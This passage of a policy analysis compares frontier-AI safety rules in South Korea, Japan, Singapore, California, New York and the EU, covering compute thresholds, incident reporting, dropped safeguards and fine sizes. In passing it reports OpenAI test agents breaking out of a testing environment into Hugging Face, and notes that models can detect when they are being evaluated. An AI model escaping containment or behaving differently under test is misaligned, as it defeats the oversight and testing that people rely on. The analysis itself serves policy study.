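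The last condition is circular, because a company has to assess a system's risks to find out whether the law requires it to assess them. A developer that found little in a brief check could conclude that Article 32 did not apply. The ministry would then have to show that the risks were serious without the assessment that would normally reveal them.

No Korean model had reached the threshold when Park wrote in early 2026. He cites the research group Epoch AI's estimates of 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The duty therefore applied to a few American companies at most. Foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if they meet any of several tests, such as annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) or an average of more than a million Korean users a day. The representative's tasks include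 submitting the safety results.

### What changed between the drafts

The September 2025 draft of the decree combined the compute threshold with criteria that the ministry would set later in a notice, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. A second draft followed in November, and MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reported that the government would finalise it largely unchanged. The final decree contains the extra criteria itself, so the ministry cannot change them by notice alone.

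The rules on incident reporting changed more. The 2025 package also included a draft safety notice with deadlines for incident reports, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. When the Act took effect, companies had only non-binding guidelines on incident reporting, and the ministry was still consulting on a binding notice in August 2026.

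Civil society groups called the regulation in the drafts "virtually non-existent", while companies feared for their competitiveness, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). The civil society groups' criticism fits the rules on high-impact AI better than it fits Article 32, which covers the largest systems. According to Park, the ministry's high-impact rules exclude most uses in which a person stays involved in the decision, but the ministry made only narrow changes for the largest systems.

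### The proposed 24-hour deadline

The August 2026 draft notice would require companies to report a safety accident to the ministry in three steps. The first report would be due within 24 hours of the company learning of the accident. The company would then have seven days from the first report to report on its initial response, and 15 days from the first report to submit a final report. The final report would have to cover the cause, the damage, the removal of any remaining risk, and a plan to prevent a repeat.

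These deadlines are much shorter than those in California and the EU code. California allows 15 days for an ordinary first report, and the EU code allows up to 60 days after an incident is resolved for the final one. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objects to the Korean deadlines in its comments, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026). It argues that a company may be unable to find the cause and remove the remaining risk in 15 days, and that paperwork could take staff away from dealing with the accident. It wants a longer first deadline and no fixed date for the final report. The concern about the final report is reasonable, but without a fixed date a company could delay indefinitely. The first report requires little analysis, so the ministry could keep its short deadline and allow more time to establish the cause.

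The draft defines accidents broadly, covering cases in which a risk to life, physical safety or fundamental rights materialises because of an AI failure, or in which the failure seriously harms public safety. BSA points out that fundamental rights in the Korean constitution include privacy and property, so even fairly minor errors might count. It proposes limiting reports to concrete and serious harm, such as death, serious injury or major property damage.

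That change would reduce reports of trivial incidents but could also exclude important warnings like the Hugging Face breach, in which nobody was hurt. Under the Korean draft, an intrusion into private data or property could be enough to require a report, if OpenAI's system met the decree's conditions and Korean law applied. The Act covers conduct abroad only if it affects the Korean market or users, which would be hard to prove for an attack on an American company.

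The draft also covers companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, and a customer fine-tunes it with another 1.5 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26. If this counts as a "substantial modification", a term the draft does not define, the customer takes on all the duties in Article 32, including assessing risks from the original training, even though it may know nothing about the training data. The original developer has no duties.

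BSA would make the customer responsible only for risks that its own changes create. This is fairer to the customer, but nobody would have to assess the dangers already in the original model. The ministry could address this by requiring the original developer to share its test results with customers whose changes would take the model over the threshold.

### Fines, the grace period and amendments

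The minister can inspect companies and order them to correct or suspend what they are doing, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The maximum fine for failing to notify users or appoint a local representative is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. The summary lists no fine for breaking Article 32 itself, though a company can be fined for disobeying a corrective order. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about fifty times higher. An order to suspend a popular service in South Korea would cost a large developer far more than the fine.

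Investigations and fines are unlikely before 2027. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for both, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. The Act's duties still apply to companies during this period. A bill to postpone the Act's regulations for three years failed to win support in committee, according to Park.

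The National Assembly has already amended the Act once, with changes that took effect in January and July 2026. The changes cover matters such as the national AI strategy council and public-sector use of AI, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The expert group that the ministry convened in March to review the Act is more relevant to developers. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider whether the compute threshold is still suitable and whether the duties should apply to a model or to each system that uses it. BSA asked the ministry to delay the notice until the review ends. Park also wants the threshold reconsidered, because newer models gain much of their ability from computing power used while answering, which a training threshold does not count.

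### Japan's Act and the Hiroshima code

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Park describes the Act's approach as "soft law" that relies on government guidance, cooperation and international norms instead of penalties. The Act gives companies a duty to cooperate with government policy on AI. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies involved guidance or advice, but the Act does not let it fine them or block a model.

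The detailed recommendations are in the AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and economy ministries last revised in March 2026 as 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026). The guidelines have common principles for all businesses, including safety, security and transparency, and a section based on the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 group of large democracies began that process in 2023, when Japan chaired it, and published a voluntary code of conduct that October for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. The code has no compute threshold. Its main safety measures are to:

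- identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release, using both internal and independent external testing;
- look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release;
- publish each system's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses;
- share information about incidents with other developers, governments and researchers;
- adopt and disclose risk management policies;
- protect model weights with physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders;
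- help users identify AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks.

The code asks developers to pay attention to risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also says organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety. This wording goes further than that of SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, but a developer that ignored the code in Japan would break the law only if its conduct also breached a statute.

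The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a voluntary scheme in which companies publish reports on how they apply the code. This puts some pressure on companies because readers can compare their answers, but a company with poor safeguards can choose not to take part.

### Singapore's frameworks for generative AI and agents

Singapore has no general AI safety statute. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, which the government's media and technology regulator and the AI Verify Foundation published in May 2024, is voluntary and sets no compute threshold. The country's 2023 national AI strategy, which Park quotes, favours measures that are "risk-based, tiered, and adapted" to particular sectors and uses.

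The framework recommends that developers use established safety techniques, such as fine-tuning and filters on requests and answers. They should test models with benchmarks and red-teaming, and disclose the results along with the data they used, their safeguards and the model's limits. The framework compares this disclosure to a food label. It also recommends independent testing, channels for reporting vulnerabilities, incident reporting proportionate to the harm, and ways to trace AI-generated content. Other parts cover how developers and their customers should divide responsibility, data quality, safety research and public benefit.

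In January 2026 the regulator added a framework for AI agents, mainly for organisations that deploy agents they have built or bought. These organisations should choose suitable tasks, give each agent only the tools and data it needs, and be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline. People should approve important or irreversible actions, such as large payments. Organisations should also test agents before use, release them gradually, monitor them, and train the staff who work with them. Restricting what an agent can reach addresses the kind of failure in the Hugging Face breach more directly than a content filter would.

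Companies have commercial and legal reasons to follow Singapore's frameworks. The country's data protection law is binding, and a bank remains answerable to its financial regulator when it uses another company's model. The bank will therefore probably ask its supplier for test results, and following an official framework is a convenient way to provide them. Singapore also offers testing tools through AI Verify, which lower the cost. These incentives are strongest for companies selling to banks, hospitals and government bodies, and much weaker for a foreign laboratory deciding how to protect an unreleased model, since no customer in Singapore is using it yet.

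### Safeguards in the three countries

In the table, "absent" means that the texts on advanced AI described above do not include the safeguard. The binding Korean duties apply only to systems that meet all of the decree's conditions.

| Safeguard | South Korea | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing and reducing risks | Binding | Recommended | Recommended |
| Monitoring and responding to incidents | Binding | Recommended | Recommended |
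| Reporting incidents | Recommended; binding deadlines proposed in August 2026 | Recommended | Recommended |
| Publishing safeguards or risk policies | Absent for very large systems; binding for high-impact AI | Recommended | Recommended |
| Independent testing | Absent from Article 32 | Recommended | Recommended |
| Security of model weights | Absent from Article 32 | Recommended | General security only, recommended |
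| Ability to shut a system down | Recommended for high-impact AI | Absent from the Hiroshima code | Recommended for agents |

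## Why measures were dropped or left to the developer

The legislatures of California and New York each passed a bill with binding safeguards, but the governors did not accept them, and both states ended up with laws that mostly require developers to describe their own safeguards. South Korea borrowed from California's bill, SB 1047, after California had abandoned it. The EU code had a different limit, since it can only explain how to meet duties that the AI Act already contains.

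### The veto message

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's choice of which models to cover. He wrote that thresholds based on cost and computing power would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He did not object to any safeguard by name, and did not mention the shutdown duty, the audits or the release ban.

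Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. He agreed that developers needed safety protocols and that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. He also accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

The complaint about small models is a reason to cover more developers, not to give large ones fewer duties. The complaint about use is more serious, since a model that only summarises emails seems to need little regulation. But the same model may also be able to help with a cyberattack, and its developer cannot control what every customer asks. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi replies that a state must either make sure developers build powerful systems safely or restrict how people use them, and he thinks nobody could enforce such restrictions. He is right about the worst cases, because someone who steals a model's weights will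 ignore any limits on its use.

Silicon Valley was the main opponent of the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Opponents feared that the bill would make developers liable for other people's misuse and would harm open models. Supporters thought delay was the greater danger. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats might appear quickly.

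### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group on frontier AI. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would publish their safety practices and report incidents, outsiders would evaluate models, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

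The group favoured transparency partly because the evidence was uncertain. It called methods for evaluating models "nascent and ad hoc", and described the evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks, hacking and loss of control as growing but still unclear. It argued that disclosure rules would help later lawmakers decide what else to require. It cited the tobacco industry as a warning, because suppressed research there had left consumers and state governments without the facts they needed.

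Bommasani and colleagues argued against waiting because early choices about a technology are hard to reverse, and gave the design of the internet as an example. They reported that models had improved sharply since the veto, and cited a result in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. They also warned that models could often detect when they were being tested, so test results might understate the danger.

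Senator Scott Wiener used the group's recommendations to build SB 53, but the final law relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. In July 2025 he agreed to amendments from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that required yearly audits from 2030. The committee accepted that there were too few qualified auditors, so it gave the market four years to grow. It also argued that a legal requirement would help create that market, which is plausible, since few firms will train auditors if no one has to hire them. Another amendment required developers to disclose whether they could shut their models down, but did not require them to be able to do so.

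On 5 September the audits disappeared. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), amendments that day also:

- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
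- made assessments of risk from internal use confidential.

The enacted law does not include the shutdown disclosure either.

These changes came out of private talks. In the hearing transcript published as CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener says he worked with "stakeholders including the administration", and Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, also describes negotiations with stakeholders and the governor's administration. Neither identifies who wanted the audits removed. Wiener had already lost one bill to a veto, so he had good reason to settle the terms before this one reached the governor. The committee approved the new version by 12 votes to 1.

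Anthropic supported SB 53 in a letter reproduced by the California Legislature, welcoming disclosure in place of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". The company said the bill would write into law practices that it and its competitors already followed, and would stop companies from cutting back on them to compete. Wiener had earlier promoted the bill's lack of liability for harms, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A law based on existing practice is easier to pass and protects against backsliding, but it requires little new from the companies that already do the most.

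SB 53 also does little to fix the fault Newsom found in SB 1047. It still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it reserves the heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups pointed this out, quoting the working group's warning that thresholds based on a developer's size could miss small companies with powerful models, such as DeepSeek. Newsom signed the bill anyway, so how much a bill demanded of developers probably mattered more to him than his veto message suggested.

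### The agreement in New York

Governor Hochul wrote in her approval memorandum that she was signing the RAISE Act "on the basis of" an agreement with the legislature on "certain clarifications". These included published safety frameworks with "standardized criteria", incident reports within 72 hours, and a new state office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* quotes the memorandum.

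The word "clarifications" understates the changes, which removed a ban on unsafe releases. Hochul's complaint that the original bill lacked specificity had some merit, because terms such as "appropriate" safeguards and "unreasonable" risk leave a lot to the courts. That complaint explains why the new text lists ten subjects for a protocol to cover, but not why the ban had to be removed, since the legislature could have kept it and defined its terms.

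A deadline gave Governor Hochul a strong position. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews notes that the bill would have died if she had not acted by the end of 2025. The sponsors could accept her changes or risk having no law. Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which clashed with the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards.

Some of that pressure was electoral. Leading the Future, a political action committee, planned to target the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, in his run for Congress. It called the earlier version of the bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the AI race. The plan shows how hard the bill's opponents were prepared to fight, but it is not evidence that the committee's campaign changed Hochul's mind.

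Bores and the Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, presented the outcome as a victory. Bores said the law had "raised the floor for what AI safety legislation can look like". The negotiations did add transparency reports, disclosure filings by large developers and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, all of which the June 2025 bill lacked. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that large developers pay for the oversight. The sponsors also seem to have won a small concession on fines. Davis Wright Tremaine mentions reports that Hochul wanted a flat maximum of $1 million, whereas the final law allows $3 million for repeat violations.

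The new office could prove very useful because it has its own funding, can hire people who understand AI, and can add reporting duties without a new bill. But it cannot restore the release ban, so New York gave up a restriction on developers in exchange for better information about their activities.

### The legal limits of the EU code

The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter said in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that the work involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They could not add duties to the AI Act. They also had to keep measures proportionate to the risks, which makes it harder to justify the same fixed list of measures for every model.

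The code is voluntary too, so a demanding text would have achieved little if the main developers had refused to sign it. Providers used this as leverage. When Meta declined to sign in July 2025, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code went far beyond the AI Act. Civil society groups pressed for a stricter code. Several objected that the third draft had moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a list of risks that signatories only had to consider. The final text still leaves these threats out of the four compulsory risks.

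The chairs avoided a fixed list of safeguards partly because it might become outdated. In their closing statement, they partly addressed this problem by asking the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. With such a procedure, the drafters could have named more safeguards and replaced them as the technology changed.

Leaving the choice to companies also gives officials more work, and the chairs knew that the AI Office was short of staff. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people, with much better pay and faster hiring.

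### Four explanations compared

The lack of proven methods explains why the EU code gives filters and refusal training only as examples. It also explains why the Assembly committee delayed audits until 2030, but not why the September amendments removed them, since the delay had already dealt with the shortage of auditors. It least explains the loss of the shutdown duty, because companies routinely stop and restart their own servers, and requiring them to be able to do so doesn't depend on unsettled science. The much weaker duty to disclose whether they could do it was also dropped.

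Legal limits explain the EU code's weak whistleblower provisions well, since a directive already covered the subject. But they do not explain why the final code dropped the RAND SL3 security minimum, because the AI Act's requirement of adequate cybersecurity had not changed since the third draft.

The clearest example of industry pressure is the level of detail in Californian protocols. In July the trade groups objected to describing security practices "in specific detail", which they compared to a bank publishing the location of its cameras. The legislature removed the phrase, and in September the same groups thanked Wiener for the change. They had also argued against basing duties on a developer's size, but the revenue threshold went up, and the law kept the quarterly summaries of internal risk that they called unnecessary. It is less clear whether industry pressure led to the removal of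 the audits. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observes that removing them weakened OpenAI's argument that regulation stifles innovation, but that does not prove OpenAI had them removed.

States faced the threat of federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress was again discussing a moratorium on state AI rules when SB 53 reached Newsom, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome. In the order, he complained of "50 discordant" state standards.

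The states could best answer that complaint by agreeing with each other. This helps explain why New York replaced its test based on computing costs with California's revenue test. Hochul praised the result as a "unified benchmark", but New York kept its own, shorter deadline for incident reports.

Preemption is also a poor explanation for the general move towards disclosure. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the federal government to argue that duties to publish safety frameworks are "compelled speech", which the First Amendment restricts. A state worried mainly about that argument would have had reason to make developers publish less and adopt more safeguards.

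Industry pressure seems to best explain why the American laws dropped measures or left them to developers, but it worked through governors who could refuse to sign the bills. Because the decisive talks were private, it is impossible to tell how far Newsom and Hochul gave way to companies and how far they agreed with them.

### After the incidents of 2026

Reuters reported on 9 September 2026 that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Andrews, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, had already said in December 2025 that federal legislation setting a single national standard was the best approach. A national law could free OpenAI from stricter state laws, depending on how Congress wrote it.

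Anthropic moved further, from praising SB 53 in 2025 for relying on disclosure to drafting a federal bill in 2026 that would go well beyond disclosure.

The Illinois audit requirement, the only new American law that clearly went against the trend, came before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot have caused it.

Since then, the incidents have produced stricter proposals, but apparently no stricter American law on frontier models.

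## Whether lists lead to box-ticking or set a useful floor

Several federal bills from 2026 would require named safeguards. Critics of such lists expect companies to tick boxes, while defenders expect the lists to set a minimum for every developer. There is little direct evidence for either view, because no American law has yet made frontier developers adopt a long list of safeguards, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules behind the EU code for only four months.

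### The two arguments

The critics reason as follows:

1. Drafters can list only the safeguards they know about, and models and attacks change faster than laws.
2. A developer has a limited number of safety staff, who will work first on whatever an official can check.
3. The things that are easy to check, such as whether a document exists, often have little to do with whether a model is dangerous.
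4. A developer can therefore complete the list with a dangerous model, which the public and officials then wrongly take to be safe.
5. Once completing the list is enough, a developer has no legal reason to do more, so the minimum becomes the most that anyone does.

The defenders start from competition between developers:

1. Safety work costs money and delays releases, so a careless developer can get ahead of a careful one.
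2. A minimum that binds everyone takes away that advantage.
3. An official can show that a named safeguard is missing without showing that the model is dangerous or that anyone was hurt.
4. The leading developers already have many of these safeguards, so the cost falls mainly on those that do least.

Both arguments could be right. A list might lead the worst developers to improve while giving the best ones an excuse to do no more than it requires. The overall effect would depend on how far each developer's safety measures were from the list's requirements to begin with.

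### Whether lists age and misdirect effort

The worry that lists will go out of date is well founded for safeguards inside a model. A list written for the chatbots of 2023 might have required a filter on questions and answers, which would do little about test agents that send each other messages, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Other safeguards go out of date slowly, because a developer will need to know where it stores the weights and be able to turn off its servers whatever kind of model it builds next. Drafters can avoid much of the problem by choosing carefully which safeguards to name.

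The alternative is to leave the choice to companies. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* calls the case for this reasonable, since companies understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep pace. The case would be stronger if companies had used their freedom mainly to update their safeguards. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions of companies' safety protocols and found that 75 per cent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of these revisions failed to identify 64 per cent of the material changes, including 70 per cent of the weakenings and 52 per cent of the improvements. The overall figure falls to 30 per cent if mentioning a change without its direction or substance counts as identifying it.

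These figures may contain errors, because a language model did the first round of coding and only Zhu checked the results by hand. Some promises may also have been weakened for good reason, for instance because a test had stopped being informative. Still, the study gives little support to the idea that flexible protocols mostly improve over time.

The EU AI Office's first formal requests for information are a small piece of evidence on whether lists misdirect effort. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Noticing a missing summary takes no expertise, unlike judging whether a model's refusals withstand attack. But the office also asked developers about security, external evaluations and monitoring, and few companies build models advanced enough for those questions. The requests suggest that easily checked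 duties get attention quickly, but not that this takes attention away from harder ones.

Critics also tend to compare a list with ideal safety work rather than with the alternative in California and New York, which is a duty on developers to describe their approach to safety. A writer can describe how a company secures its model weights without any engineering work. Requiring a register of every copy of the weights leads to more safety work and less paperwork, because engineers have to build it.

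### Whether lists give false assurance and become a ceiling

A developer can meet every requirement on a list and still release a dangerous model. For example, a chatbot can meet every required pass rate in China's content tests without anyone checking whether it helps beginners make a virus.

Protocols that companies write themselves can be just as misleading. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles and concluded that it "merely provides disclosure of intent". SB 53 was likely to score badly because it relies on disclosure and the principles call for verified compliance. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their protocols, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

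If lists become a ceiling, careful developers would be expected to cut back to the legal minimum. Several developers have cut back, but there was no detailed legal minimum for them to cut back to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because of what competitors might do. This fits the defenders' account of a race between developers better than the critics' account of a ceiling. Fear of legal penalties may have contributed, since SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking its own protocol, but that effect would come from enforcing voluntary promises rather than from a list.

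A company can also loosen its own standard shortly before it applies. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, reports that Anthropic removed insider threats from its ASL-3 security standard ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had changed its view of the risk. Campos, the founder of SaferAI, which rates safety protocols, suspects the company was not ready to meet the original standard, though he thinks openly changing a commitment is better than breaking it. Whatever the motive, a legal minimum that covered insiders would have kept the protection in place.

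### How far developers are from a possible floor

How much a list would add to developers' work depends on what they already do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety protocols on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best score any of the twelve achieved on each criterion would reach 54 per cent.

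At least one company had already promised each item on a list compiled from those best commitments, so developers could hardly call any single item impossible. But even Anthropic would have had to raise its score by 20 percentage points to meet the whole list. The defenders are therefore right about how much individual items demand, but the full list would demand a lot from every company. Governance would be a good place to start, because the best commitments there would together score 75 per cent, while the median score was only 20 per cent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which does not depend on unsettled science.

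These scores measure what companies have written, and their practice may be better or worse. An earlier mapping of company practices to the third draft of the EU code, by Stelling, Yang and others, has the same limitation. The Future of Life Institute separately compared the 2025 versions of eight companies' policies with the final code's measures on model safeguards and security, and its comparison shows how large the gap between policy and practice can be. OpenAI's policy gave only illustrative examples of safeguards, yet the company released GPT-5 with refusal training, real-time monitoring and action against abusive accounts. A law requiring those three safeguards would have required little extra work from OpenAI, while a duty to follow its own policy might not have required any of them.

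Other companies' policies had different gaps. Google DeepMind's policy referred to RAND's security levels but did not specify the controls, because the company expected them to change substantially. xAI described filters and safety training but did not connect them to its risk thresholds. The comparison found no public safety protocol from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, so a required minimum would make the most difference to these three companies, if the law could apply to them.

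So far, the new laws seem to have lengthened companies' documents more than they have improved practice. For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June, five months after SB 53 took effect. Of the eight companies also graded the previous winter, one had improved overall, four had slipped and three had stayed the same. The institute found that five companies had published fuller protocols as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions. The overall grades are a rough guide to the effect of the laws, because they also cover subjects such as military use, a new indicator, and because nobody knows what the grades would have been without the laws.

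Mistral signed the EU code but received an F for its safety framework and had not published a full one. This does not prove a breach, because signatories do not have to publish the full text. CSET (2025) warned that such limited disclosure would significantly reduce public scrutiny, although it considered the code's standard far above current industry practice.

The American laws set a lower standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

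### Fixed lists in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has a longer record of fixed lists. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, certifies organisations that have five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on user access, and protection against malware. In 2015 researchers at Lancaster University assessed these controls against 200 known flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools. The controls fully or partly protected against nearly all of them. This is good evidence that the controls work when an organisation applies them properly, but weaker evidence that certification keeps a firm protected, since a certified firm may stop installing updates.

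The British government also cites insurance data showing that organisations with the controls make 92 per cent fewer claims. The figure probably overstates the benefit, because firms that volunteer for certification may already care about security and might have made fewer claims anyway. A fairer test would compare firms that needed the certificate to win a government contract with similar firms that did not.

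The payment-card standard is a longer list, and card companies impose it by contract on businesses that handle card data. Few shops can afford to refuse cards, so there is less self-selection. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, but thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from it before the end of the year. In 2020 Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, reported that only about 28 per cent of organisations had maintained full compliance. Defenders of the standard reply that hacked companies usually turn out to have been breaking it at the time. That is weak evidence, because investigators search hacked companies much more thoroughly than others and so are more likely to find a lapse.

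These findings are most useful for protecting model weights. The EU code's security list includes many of the same basic controls, and a thief can break in through an employee's laptop in the same way at an AI company as at a shop. The findings are much less useful for judging safeguards inside a model or defences against foreign intelligence services, which Cyber Essentials does not aim to stop. Insurers can compare thousands of ordinary hacking claims, but nobody can count the biological attacks that a model's refusals prevented, so a useless safeguard could stay on an AI list for years before anyone noticed.

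### The first enforcement cases

California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach is an example of enforcement that doesn't rely on a named safeguard. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither report mentions SB 53.

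In its nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Lawyers could argue about that balance for years, but if a statute had required developers to keep such tests isolated from the internet, Bonta could have relied largely on OpenAI's own account of how its agents got out. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, but this objection would be weaker if the law had required the same safeguard of all of them.

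The suit also shows that a state can act without a list. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to make changes and give up profits from the practices he considers risky, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

SB 53 has even less of a record. Fortune reported an alleged breach in February, but whether it was one depended on how to read an ambiguous passage in OpenAI's protocol. No public penalty appears to have followed.

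In Europe, the AI Office is still gathering information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August, five days earlier than Mondaq does. Mätzler adds that the office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had and how they changed their practices in response. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, the signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims, such as those about evaluation results.

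*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". In the first four months, the only enforcement reported has been regulators asking questions.

### When ignoring a duty is cheaper

Minimum requirements do little to restrain a company that would rather pay the fine than comply. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual global turnover and has spent $200 million on computing power to train its latest model. SB 1047's main fines depended on the training cost and applied only where a violation caused harm or threatened it imminently. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have fixed maximums. The EU's maximum for model providers is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect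 AI models, block market access*), so this developer could be fined up to $600 million.

| Law | Calculation | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation | First fine as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 10%, then 30%, of $200 million | $20 million | $60 million | 0.1% |
| SB 53 | Fixed | $1 million | $1 million | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Fixed | $1 million | $3 million | 0.005% |
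| EU AI Act | 3% of $20 billion | $600 million | $600 million | 3% |

A developer that cared only about money would ignore a duty if meeting it cost more than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay. Suppose one duty is an outside evaluation that costs $500,000 and does not delay the release, and another is a longer evaluation that delays it by four weeks. If the developer expects the new model to bring in an extra $1 billion a year, that delay costs it about $77 million in sales. The next table shows how likely the maximum fine for a first violation would have to be to make each evaluation cheaper than skipping it.

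| Law | $500,000 evaluation | Four-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 2.5% | Skipping pays even if the fine is certain |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 50% | Skipping pays even if the fine is certain |
| EU AI Act | Less than 0.1% | About 13% |

For SB 1047, the 2.5 per cent must include the chance that the violation leads to harm or an imminent threat, so the bill would have deterred less than the table suggests. In California and New York, the developer can also leave the evaluation out of its protocol, which is cheaper. Only the EU fine is large enough to make the four-week delay worthwhile, and only if the developer thinks it has at least a one-in-eight chance of paying the fine in full.

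An authority may well impose less than the maximum, but it might also count several violations where a developer sees one. Other sanctions can cost more than the fine. An order taking the model off the market for three months would cost the developer about $250 million in sales, more than four times the largest SB 1047 fine in this example. The AI Office can demand corrective steps as well as impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

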